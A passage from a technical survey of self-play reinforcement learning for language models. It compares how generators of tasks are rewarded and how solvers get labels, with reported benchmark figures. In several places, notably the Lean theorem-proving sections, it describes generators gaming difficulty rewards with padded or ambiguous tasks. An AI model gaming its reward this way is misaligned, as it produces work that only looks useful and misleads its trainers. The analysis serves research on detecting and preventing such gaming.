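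After two rounds, the average over seven measures of chat, instruction following and mathematics rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 7.19% to 12.40%, but its chat win rate fell slightly. Llama improved at chat, from 24.12% to 27.86%, but hardly changed at mathematics. The choice of filter made little difference. After one round, Qwen averaged 34.96 with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65 with all of them and 34.04 with the upper half.

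Without a judge, grading noise cannot widen the gap, but δ has a similar flaw. It measures how much a hint changes the solver's behavior, whether or not the change is an improvement, so a misleading hint can score as high as a useful one. Huang and colleagues' theorem includes a term for wrongly ordered pairs and guarantees a good solver only if filtering keeps that term small. They do not measure how often the hinted answer is better.

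### Hints with a program as grader: SPADE

SPADE, by Liu and colleagues, also uses hints but measures their effect on results. Each environment is a Python program that runs a game or a tool-use task and calculates the reward. The regret estimate compares 16 attempts with the hint to 16 without it.

Unlike eva's gap, this estimate can detect a task like D. In one generated game, the solver's average return was 0 without the hint and 1 with it. If all unaided attempts returned 0, eva's gap would have been zero regardless of the number of attempts.

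A memory stores past environments with their regret scores and supplies high-regret ones as starting points for new designs. Each design also draws on a document from a large text collection. The table gives averages over eight mathematics, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on generated games.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
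| SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without memory | 53.2 |
| Without documents | 53.5 |
| Generator neither trained nor given memory | 40.5 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Generator rewarded by deviation from the solver's recent average | 55.9 |

Removing the memory eliminated 5.1 of the 8.1 points gained. The regret estimate's contribution is less clear, because it makes up only 40% of the generator's reward. The other 60% is highest when the solver's unaided win rate is between 40% and 60%, and falls off outside that range. Liu and colleagues did not test this part alone. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the regret estimate was below zero for long stretches, yet their averages rose by 5.2 and 5.7 points.

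True regret cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that the hint misled the solver or that chance outweighed the hint's effect. SPADE replaces negative estimates with zero, which limits underestimates but not overestimates. If a hint is useless and the solver wins half its games with or without it, the corrected estimate still averages about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A memory that favours high scores will also tend to pick the environments whose estimates were most inflated by chance. But this noise comes from the small number of games, so SPADE could reduce it by playing more, whereas eva cannot remove a reward model's errors by sampling more responses.

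## Pass rates that mislead: majority votes, ambiguous questions and a changing solver

A program decides the outcome of each SPADE game, but R-Zero has no comparable check for its mathematics problems. Its measured pass rate is only the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one, so a question can look ideally difficult for reasons unrelated to its difficulty.

### How ambiguity passes for difficulty

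Suppose the generator asks how many ways four people can sit around a table, without stating whether rotating everyone by one seat counts as a new arrangement. The answer is 24 if it does and 6 if it doesn't. A solver that can do both calculations correctly but picks a reading at random might answer 24 five times and 6 five times. The measured pass rate is then 0.5, and R-Zero's rule, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, gives the generator the maximum reward of 1.

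The table compares this with other questions and leaves out the penalty for repetition. R-Zero trains the solver on questions with three to seven matching answers.

| Question | Ten answers | Measured p̂ | Generator's reward | Used for training? | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, solved half the time | 5 right, 5 different wrong ones | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Right |
| Two readings | 5 for each reading | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Depends on the tie-break |
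| Clear, with a common mistake | 3 right, 5 with the same mistake, 2 others | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Wrong |
| Contradictory, no answer exists | 4 the same, 6 different | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes | Meaningless |
| Clear, mistake in every attempt | 10 with the same mistake | 1 | 0 | No | Wrong |

An exact 5–5 split occurs a quarter of the time. Across all possible splits, the seating question earns an average reward of about 0.75 and passes the filter 89% of the time. A clear question that the solver gets right half the time earns the same average if the wrong answers are all different, so the reward cannot distinguish the two questions. Sampling 100 answers instead of ten wouldn't help, because the average reward for both questions would rise to about 0.92.

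In the T-mazes, the solver could never do better than guess, but on an ambiguous question it can raise its measured pass rate to 100% by always choosing the same interpretation. Training on the pseudo-label pushes it to do that. The generator then stops earning a reward for that question and has to find a new ambiguity.

The third row is worse for the solver, because training rewards the common mistake and penalises the three correct answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the mistake then becomes more frequent and wins later votes by a larger margin. It also found that wrong majorities become much more common on harder benchmarks, and a difficulty reward encourages harder questions.

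*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measured how often majority votes are wrong, using questions about videos whose correct answers a program could compute. A majority vote would have given the wrong label in 52.5% of 7,420 groups of eight attempts. In 26.3% of all groups, at least one attempt was right but was outvoted, and in 14.8% all eight chose the same wrong option. R-Zero's filter would discard the unanimous groups but keep most of the split ones.

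Self-Questioning Language Models does not have the generator supply answers where no checker exists, because the generator and solver come from the same pretrained model and are equally prone to error. A majority vote has a similar weakness, since every vote comes from one model. An ambiguous question also earns the paper's threshold reward more easily than it earns R-Zero's reward. With ten attempts, the seating question would earn the full threshold reward 99.8% of the time.

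### What happened to R-Zero's labels

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 of R-Zero's filtered questions from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. The share of pseudo-labels that matched GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. The questions were becoming harder, as the first-round solver answered 59% of the first-round questions correctly but only 47% of those from the third round.

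Performance eventually fell at every model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. Huang and colleagues' follow-up casts doubt on the obvious explanation, worsening labels. They checked the labels for three model sizes, this time with Google's Gemini as the judge, and also tried a version in which one model was both generator and solver.

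| Round | Correct labels, 0.6B | Correct labels, 1.7B | Correct labels, 4B | Mathematics score, 4B | Correct labels, shared 4B | Mathematics score, shared 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 48.06 | 63.4% | 47.31 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 48.44 | 46.6% | 46.95 |
| 3 | 50.8% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 49.12 | 32.6% | 45.57 |
| 4 | 44.0% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 46.52 | 33.8% | 43.89 |

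(Gemini's figures are lower than GPT-4o's, so the absolute numbers depend on the judge.)

No single level of label accuracy predicts the decline. The 0.6B model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. In each round, the three models' label accuracies were within 3.4 points of one another, so differences in accuracy cannot explain why the smallest model declined first. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-generated data causes a more general degradation, in which a model loses variety or amplifies its own biases.

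Using one model for both roles worked less well than using separate models. The shared model peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate in every round. Huang and colleagues think that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Label accuracy doesn't fully explain the decline, because the shared model was already getting worse at 46.6% label accuracy, while the separate solver had its best score at a similar 48.8%. These results may not apply to Absolute Zero, whose shared model learns from answers computed by running Python instead of from majority votes.

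In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid, meaning free of ambiguous definitions, missing conditions and contradictions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, it was 27.64%.

The filter therefore made the problem worse, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove bad questions. It selects questions with moderate agreement, which flawed questions like the seating one often produce, and discards valid questions that the solver always gets right.

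To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second set while trying to keep their subject and difficulty the same. The model scored 46.17 before training, 46.54 after training on the original set and 49.91 after training on the repaired one. The invalid questions therefore cancelled almost all of the benefit, although a stronger model's rewriting may have improved the questions in other ways too.

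Over ten rounds, R-Zero's score rose to 49.10 and then fell to 34.60, far below where it started. Even among the valid questions from the tenth round, only 2.06% of the majority answers used as labels were correct.

### Wrong labels that cancel and wrong labels that add up

Half of the 4B model's labels were wrong in the third round, and it still improved. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for results like this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions, and Wilson et al. estimate that a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the solver's output on that question, and that the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless the errors from different questions push the parameters in the same direction.

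Errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel across a batch. With B questions, a signal that all of them share grows in proportion to B, while these errors grow only with √B, so quadrupling the batch quadruples the signal but only doubles the errors. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and a larger batch doesn't help.

Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority labels with the update from correct labels by measuring the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means the update partly undoes the correct one. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine for majority labels was about 1 in all five models they tested. They then corrupted the correct labels for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the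 same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers counted as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right, reduced it to 0.29. Flipping about 31% by that rule reduced it to −0.13.

These experiments used existing mathematics problems and training runs of only 20 steps. Even so, training on correct labels raised the accuracy of the majority answer on 500 held-out problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority labels raised it to 77.2%.

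A trained generator may also remove the variety that lets errors cancel. In R-Zero's training data, Li and colleagues found that the five most common types of question made up 17% of a sample in the first round and 69% in the fifth. The repetition penalty compares wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups and gave each question in it only a small penalty. *R-Diverse* (2026) blames R-Zero's decline on this kind of hidden repetition. If the solver makes the same mistake on every variant of a question, the errors no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail in such conditions, but none of these papers measured whether the solver repeated its mistakes across variants in R-Zero's later rounds.

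Li and colleagues' results suggest that invalid questions do more harm than repeated ones in long runs. Their system penalises both and kept its gains for ten rounds. It declined mildly without the repetition check and collapsed without the validity check.

A solver can also collapse when every label is correct. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming problems with a reliable checker. In a 200-step run using a basic policy-gradient method, the model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero. With GRPO, the success rate still fell by an average of about 17 points between the peak and the end of each 20-step stretch of training. Lin attributes the collapse to the model's outputs becoming too narrow. Some of R-Zero's decline may therefore come from prolonged reinforcement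 learning itself.

### Removing the execution filter

Absolute Zero uses Python both to supply the answers and to filter out programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this filter and the rewards each matter in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles on a task where the solver predicts a Python program's output.

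They varied the generator's reward, the solver's reward and whether the filter was on. The generator's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate, measured against either the program's real output or the output the generator had stated. The solver's reward was either 1 for matching the real output or, without access to that output, the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer.

Pu and colleagues repeated the seven combinations on a "twin" task that uses a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer.

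| Generator's pass rate measured against | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stated output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Stated output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
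| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Stated output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, success depended on the filter. Every run with it reached at least 0.67, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. Without it, every run ended below 0.01, even when the solver was rewarded for the real output.

The twin task shows that two different failures produced this result. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, removing the filter also lowered accuracy on the twin task. An agreement reward is highest when all 16 attempts give the same answer, right or wrong. All the advantages are then zero, so there is no gradient to correct the answers. Within about 200 steps of the Python runs, the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong.

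When the solver was rewarded for matching the real output, accuracy on the twin task stayed near its starting level, though the test had only 150 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The failure on the Python task must therefore come from something the artificial language rules out. Pu and colleagues found that the generator filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals are displayed, or side effects. A solver cannot learn to predict such outputs, even when it is rewarded for matching the real ones.

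Pu and colleagues found that a solver rewarded for agreement eventually earns more reward on ambiguous tasks than on clean ones, because a false consensus is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The generator can also be rewarded for bad tasks. Its reward, as Pu and colleagues define it, has no cut-off at a pass rate of zero, so a program with an unpredictable output can earn the maximum.

Pu and colleagues also report a *grounded proposer paradox*. With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, accuracy on the Python task collapsed faster when the generator's reward used real outputs than when it used stated ones. They suggest that a generator rewarded on real outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts more easily converge on one answer. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only two runs and accuracy on the Python task ended near zero in both. On the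 twin task, the run with real outputs finished higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18.

In further runs, Pu and colleagues had the filter admit a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. Neither role's reward used real outputs. The first column gives the share of those programs that the filter admitted, and the share of bad tasks in the training pool could be higher or lower.

| Share of failing programs admitted | Accuracy on output prediction |
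|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The problem appeared in the training data much earlier than in the test results. At a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. At a 40% leak, the average on a broader test that included other coding tasks was still slightly above its starting value, even though output prediction had collapsed.

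In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. The late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, which is odd, and Pu and colleagues don't explain it. Results probably vary considerably between runs, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

Reward design should therefore compute a difficulty score only for tasks that have passed a validity check. If validity is just one term in a weighted sum, a flawed task that looks ideally difficult can still get the highest total. Improving the reward is also less urgent than fixing the filter, since using real outputs for the solver's reward added only 0.04 on the Python task once the filter was on. Pu and colleagues go further and conclude that no reward is enough without a filter. Their experiments don't establish this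 in general, because every generator reward they tried was 1 minus some version of the pass rate. They did not test learnability, or Absolute Zero's rule of giving no reward for a task that the solver always fails.

### What execution cannot check

Running a program shows what it does but doesn't establish that it does what the question asks. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) demonstrated this by fine-tuning a model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote one-sentence specifications and matching programs, and trained on its own answers. Its solver received the specification but not the program.

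In the first round of one run, the program's output contained the misreading in all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model read "at most" correctly in no more than 3% of its answers to test questions. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs, this figure was between 23% and 58%. This remedy requires a second model without the error, and in practice people may not know which errors a model has.

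Correct reference answers were not always enough either. Chauhan and colleagues also trained the model to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" number, which it did in at least 99% of its answers. When graded against correct reference answers, the model then failed almost every attempt at such a question. The training filter kept only tasks with one to seven correct answers out of eight, so it discarded nearly all the questions that could have corrected the mistake. Maze D illustrates the same problem, but here the cause was a consistent mistake.

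### Chasing a solver that keeps changing

Even an accurate pass rate goes out of date as the solver trains. Prioritized level replay can retest old levels, but a trained generator's parameters still reflect how earlier versions of the solver performed.

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, analyse this with a model in which a single number τ describes a question's difficulty and another, φ, describes the solver's ability. The probability of a correct answer is

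p = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ)).

It equals one half when difficulty and ability match. The generator's reward is −|p − ½|, so it is highest at τ = φ.

Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the generator writes questions of difficulty 0.20, which are slightly too hard. The reward pushes the generator to write easier questions, say of difficulty 0.15. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 0.50.

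| Solver | Pass rate at difficulty 0.20 | Pass rate at difficulty 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (ability 0) | 45.0% | 46.3% |
| After training (ability 0.50) | 57.4% | 58.7% |

The generator's update moved the pass rate closer to 50% for the old solver but further from 50% for the new one. The original questions were already too easy for the new solver, and the update made them easier still. Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the questions are too hard for the old solver but too easy for the new one, if the generator's update is small. Neither noise nor an excessive learning rate causes it.

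The theorem is narrower than the paper's conclusion that training the generator and solver together is inherently unstable. The generator's step is still in the right direction if the questions are already too easy, or so hard that they remain too hard after the solver improves. The proof also covers only one step. In the next round, the generator is rewarded based on the new solver and can correct its direction. In this simple model, a generator that fully adapts in every round would always be one step behind a steadily improving solver, but its questions would not swing back and forth.

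Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero and found that question difficulty rose and fell between rounds. They tested the solver from every round on the questions from every round, taking DeepSeek-V3.2's answers as correct. Training was meant to make each generator's questions harder than the last. The third generator's questions were harder, but the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Solvers averaged about 44% accuracy on the questions meant for them, with no sign of settling at 50%.

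A changing solver could cause this pattern, but so could other faults. R-Zero trains its generator to produce questions on which 50% of the solver's answers match the majority answer, not questions it gets right 50% of the time. Wrong majority labels would therefore keep accuracy below agreement. A shift towards different types of question or more invalid ones could also change the difficulty for all solvers.

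### Fixed difficulty targets

Fan and colleagues' system, DARC, trains the generator and solver in two separate stages:

1. The generator receives a document and a target pass rate of 80%, 50% or 20%. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between this target and the pass rate of a fixed model that never trains. A question that is not based on the document earns −1.
2. The trained generator writes up to 20,000 questions for each target.
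3. The solver trains on the easy questions first, then the medium ones and then the hard ones. The pseudo-labels are majority votes among answers that the same solver gives with the document in view, while in training it sees only the question.

The table gives average scores over nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. SPICE also bases its questions on documents, but adjusts their difficulty to the current solver.

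| Model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

DARC beat SPICE by about two points each time, but fixed targets are only one of several differences between them. Fan and colleagues removed parts of DARC separately, using Qwen3-4B-Base:

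| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.1 | 27.9 |
| Full system | 66.7 | 34.1 |
| Labels voted without the document | 65.0 | 33.6 |
| Generator not trained for the task | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| Easy questions only | 65.3 | 32.7 |

Training DARC's generator to hit its targets added 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning, and using all three difficulty levels instead of only the easiest added 1.4 in both. These are small shares of the total gains of 13.6 and 6.2. No experiment let the target change with the solver while keeping the rest of DARC the same, so the results don't show whether fixing the target helped.

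Removing the document from the voting had a comparable effect, though it is unclear why. Fan and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt on cases where the votes with and without the document differed. The prompt with the document did better only 50.9% of the time for this model, and 39.2% of the time when the document was long.

Fixed targets make questions easier to reuse with other models than a target that follows one solver would. Several other models also scored highest on the easy questions and lowest on the hard ones. Questions written by the 4-billion-parameter generator raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 63.3 to 70.9, almost as much as questions from its own generator, which raised it to 71.1.

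But a fixed difficulty scale eventually becomes too easy for the solver. In DARC, "hard" questions are those the original, untrained model answers correctly 20% of the time. As the solver improves, even these become easy, and the generator has no harder level to target. Researchers would then have to measure difficulty against a stronger model and retrain the generator, so the scale would still change, but less often and in larger steps.

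## Tasks of the right difficulty that teach the solver nothing

The solvers in the previous section often trained on wrong labels or on questions with no single right answer. Formal theorem proving avoids both problems. A statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has an exact meaning, and the Lean compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The share of accepted proofs therefore accurately estimates the solver's pass rate. But a generator rewarded for hitting a particular pass rate can still fill the training set with theorems that don't help the solver prove anything else.

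### Many theorems share one pass rate

*CompassPlay* points out that tasks with the same pass rate can exercise different skills and differ in how much they help the solver. For example, a solver may prove one theorem only 25% of the time because the proof needs an idea it has only begun to use, and another theorem only 25% of the time because the statement is long and convoluted. A reward based only on the pass rate scores both the same, so training pushes the generator towards whichever kind it can produce most reliably.

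In Lean, adding "or" to a theorem is an easy way to lower its pass rate. To prove "A or B", the solver needs to prove only one of them. Suppose the generator takes a theorem that the solver always proves and attaches three false statements with "or". If the solver picks one of the four at random and tries to prove it, its pass rate is 25%. With eight attempts, that is almost exactly the pass rate with the highest expected reward under Absolute Zero's rule.

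Padding a true theorem with extra "or" clauses is also safe for the generator, because the theorem stays true. A more substantial theorem might be false or too hard for the solver, and the generator would then get no reward. Practice on padded theorems may teach the solver to find the one true clause, but few ordinary theorems require that skill.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues observed this kind of drift in long training runs and designed Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) to prevent it. The aim is to solve as many theorems as possible from a fixed target set. The generator, the solver and a third model, the *Guide*, all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs.

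The targets came from a large collection of problems that had been machine-translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed the ones that two existing provers found easy, and those whose negation one of the provers could prove. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random and discarded any that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323. One round of training runs as follows:

1. For each unsolved target, the generator writes one related theorem that should be easier to prove and useful for proving the target.
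2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every generated theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on the correct proofs of theorems with a pass rate of 50% or less.
4. The Guide compares each generated theorem with its target and gives it a quality score.
5. The generator trains on a reward equal to a difficulty term multiplied by the Guide's score.

The difficulty term is 1 − p̂, as in Absolute Zero. It is zero for theorems that the solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of each batch. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to the target (r) from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion (c) from 0 to 4. It also sets d to 1 if the theorem has redundant premises and to 0 otherwise. The score is

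r + (2 − c) + (1 − d) if c is at most 2, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows example rewards before the algorithm rescales them within each batch. None of the theorems has redundant premises or is among the easiest 30%.

| Generated theorem | Proofs accepted | Relevance | Complexity | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, simple conclusion | 1 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 6.1 |
| Useful, simple conclusion | 4 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
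| Unrelated, simple conclusion | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Related, many unconnected "or" clauses | 1 of 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful, simple conclusion | 0 of 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A theorem with a very convoluted conclusion receives no reward, even if its difficulty is ideal. Relevance matters less because the formula only adds it to the other ratings, so an unrelated theorem that the solver proves once can receive as much reward as a useful one that it proves half the time.

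### Results of the long run

The main run lasted about 200 rounds and produced over 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. To estimate where this share would level off, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of outputs the models have generated, R₀ is the initial share and A is the ceiling. C_mid marks the halfway point, and B controls how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling.

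The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, with the same rule for updating the solver. SGS passed the baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own ceiling was 7% higher. After 6.3 million outputs, it had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model solves with four attempts at each. This comparison is only rough, because the smaller model had trained on these theorems for many rounds.

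The baseline never solved 1,346 of the targets in 4 million outputs. SGS solved almost 10% of these, but it took 8 million outputs. A second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few of them too, since Bailey and colleagues defined the set as the targets the first run had missed.

### Removing parts of the system

Bailey and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of SGS:

| Version | Generator sees the target | Guide | Generator trained | Targets solved |
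|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Fewer than No Guide, more than the baseline |
| No target shown | No | No | Yes | No more than the baseline |

Without the Guide, the generator learned to write the padded theorems described above. The share of its theorems with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. For one target about the sides of a triangle, full SGS wrote a version that assumed an ordering of the side lengths, which is a useful step towards a proof by cases, while the version without the Guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives. Removing the Guide gave the solver many more solvable theorems than full SGS did, yet the solver proved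 fewer targets.

The low rate of "or" conclusions under full SGS is weak evidence that the Guide improves the theorems in general, because the Guide is instructed to mark such conclusions down. The number of targets solved is a fairer test, but the difference there is small. Bailey and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling varied by 1.1% when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data, and they treat smaller differences with caution. If two ceilings have independent errors of that size, the difference between them has an error of about 1.6 points, as large as the observed gap. This estimate also leaves out variation between training runs.

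Full SGS was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence for the Guide than the fitted ceilings are. But the generator's collapse into "or" statements came at around 4 million outputs, so it can't explain the earlier lead. The Guide's preference for relevant theorems may have helped from the start.

Most of SGS's advantage seems to come from showing the generator an unsolved target, with a smaller contribution from the Guide's quality score. Without a target or the Guide, the generator still wrote plenty of theorems that the solver found difficult, but after practising on them the solver proved no more targets than the baseline. With a target but no Guide, the generator's theorems were convoluted, but the solver still clearly beat the baseline.

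The frozen generator avoided the drift because it received no reward to exploit. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses a fixed model to write practice problems. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, however, the solver soon mastered most of what the frozen generator could produce, so fewer useful theorems remained and training became increasingly like the baseline.

Another analysis covered the last 300 targets that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the theorems generated for that target were suitable for training. We would expect this if training on those theorems helped the solver prove the target, but a solver improving for any other reason would also become able to prove both the target and easier related theorems.

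All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model in one domain. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems generated in a long trial run, identified flaws and wrote instructions for the Guide to penalise them. Someone using the method for another subject would have to repeat that work, and a longer run might produce flaws that the instructions don't cover. SGS doesn't train the Guide, and Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide would have to learn what makes a useful stepping stone before SGS could solve the hardest problems.

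### When the solver's attempts become too similar

A change in the solver can also stop the generator from learning. Bailey and colleagues replaced the solver's update rule with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The solver's entropy fell rapidly, so its eight attempts at a theorem became nearly identical and tended to succeed or fail together. Measured pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the difficulty term is zero, so the generator had almost no reward to learn from.

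This effect can be large. Suppose the solver has a 50% pass rate on every theorem. Then 99% of groups of eight attempts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures, and the difficulty term averages about 0.50, ignoring the rule about the easiest 30%. If the solver instead has a 99% pass rate on half the theorems and a 1% pass rate on the rest, its overall success rate is still 50%, but only 8% of groups are mixed and the difficulty term averages about 0.04.

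With CISPO, SGS had essentially the same ceiling as CISPO trained on the targets alone, so the generator added nothing even though the Guide was still in place. Pu and colleagues' solvers also converged on identical answers, but they had been rewarded for agreement, whereas the SGS solver was rewarded only for correct proofs.

With the usual update rule, entropy stayed stable and the generator learned to produce theorems with a range of pass rates. That rule excludes theorems that the solver already proves more than half the time, so it doesn't keep reinforcing proofs that are already dominant. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the new theorems also help stabilise the solver. They think CISPO could still work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they did not test either.

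### The same drift in other systems

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), an earlier theorem-proving system, included a defence against artificial difficulty. It trained its generator on the generator's own theorems that the solver had proved in at most a quarter of 32 attempts, but dropped the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements. A theorem padded with "or" clauses would have a low ratio of proof length to statement length, because its statement is long but the proof deals with only one clause. However, the filter always removes the same share, so if most of a batch is padded, most of the padded theorems will remain.

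Dong and Ma also gave more weight to theorems that resembled the unproved statements in their dataset, which serves a similar purpose to showing the generator a target. The system proved 28.5% of the dataset, up from the previous best of 13.2%. Some odd theorems still got through. From the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, the generator produced the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is 0, so the new theorem is a weaker version of what the solver already knew. When Bailey and colleagues ran this system on their own targets, SGS overtook it after about 1 million outputs.

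*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites another example, Minimo, whose generator wrote longer and more complicated theorems instead of deeper ones. Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a self-play system can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but that growth could consist entirely of increasingly complicated arithmetic.

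They therefore propose measuring how many further theorems lie within a few steps of those the solver can prove. Two theorems are one step apart only if every possible solver of a given type would have nearly the same pass rate on both. This requirement is much stricter than equal pass rates for the current solver, which are all a difficulty reward can detect.

Similar drift occurs when the tasks are software bugs. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained one model to insert bugs into working programs and then repair them. Unit tests checked both steps, and the generator earned the full reward when the solver's repair rate was intermediate. The bugs became harder but also less realistic. The solver kept improving on generated bugs, but its performance on realistic ones rose at first and then declined, with the largest decline on bugs that people had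 written or edited.

Choi and colleagues tried two remedies based on 900 reference bugs written by people and language models. One mixed these bugs into the solver's training, and the other rewarded the generator for producing similar bugs. The table gives average repair rates on separate programs with bugs from the same four sources.

| Training | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
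| With reference bugs in the solver's training | 29.5% |
| With a reward for similarity to reference bugs | 30.9% |
| With both | 36.1% |

The combination helped mainly with bugs from language models. On bugs written by people, the repair rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, although drift was supposed to be most harmful there. The study is also not fully independent of SGS, because they share two authors. Dong and Ma are not fully independent of it either, because both co-authored the SGS paper.

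In *GASP*, a separate group (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) used real programming problems to guide Absolute Zero's generator. They selected 146 problems that their model could not solve even after reinforcement learning. The generator writes an easier variant of one of these, then a harder version of that variant without seeing the original. Over three training runs, the solvers solved 11 of the 146 at least once. A published Absolute Zero model solved none, but this is weak evidence that GASP works better, because Jana and colleagues had already removed every problem that an Absolute Zero model could solve.

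A fairer comparison used 216 other programming problems, with 20 attempts at each. The guided solvers succeeded on 33.7% and the Absolute Zero model on 31.2%. However, when asked for a harder problem, the guided generator still often created artificial difficulty by just adding constraints. In one example, it added diagonal connections and "additional complex patterns of walls" to a question about the largest open area in a grid.

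## Rewarding the generator for what the solver learns

A task can have the right difficulty and still teach nothing useful, as the padded theorems showed. A more direct approach is to reward the generator for *learning progress*, which is how much the solver improves after practising on the task. Measuring this requires choosing which problems to test the solver on and how much practice to allow before the test.

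### Learning progress as a teaching signal

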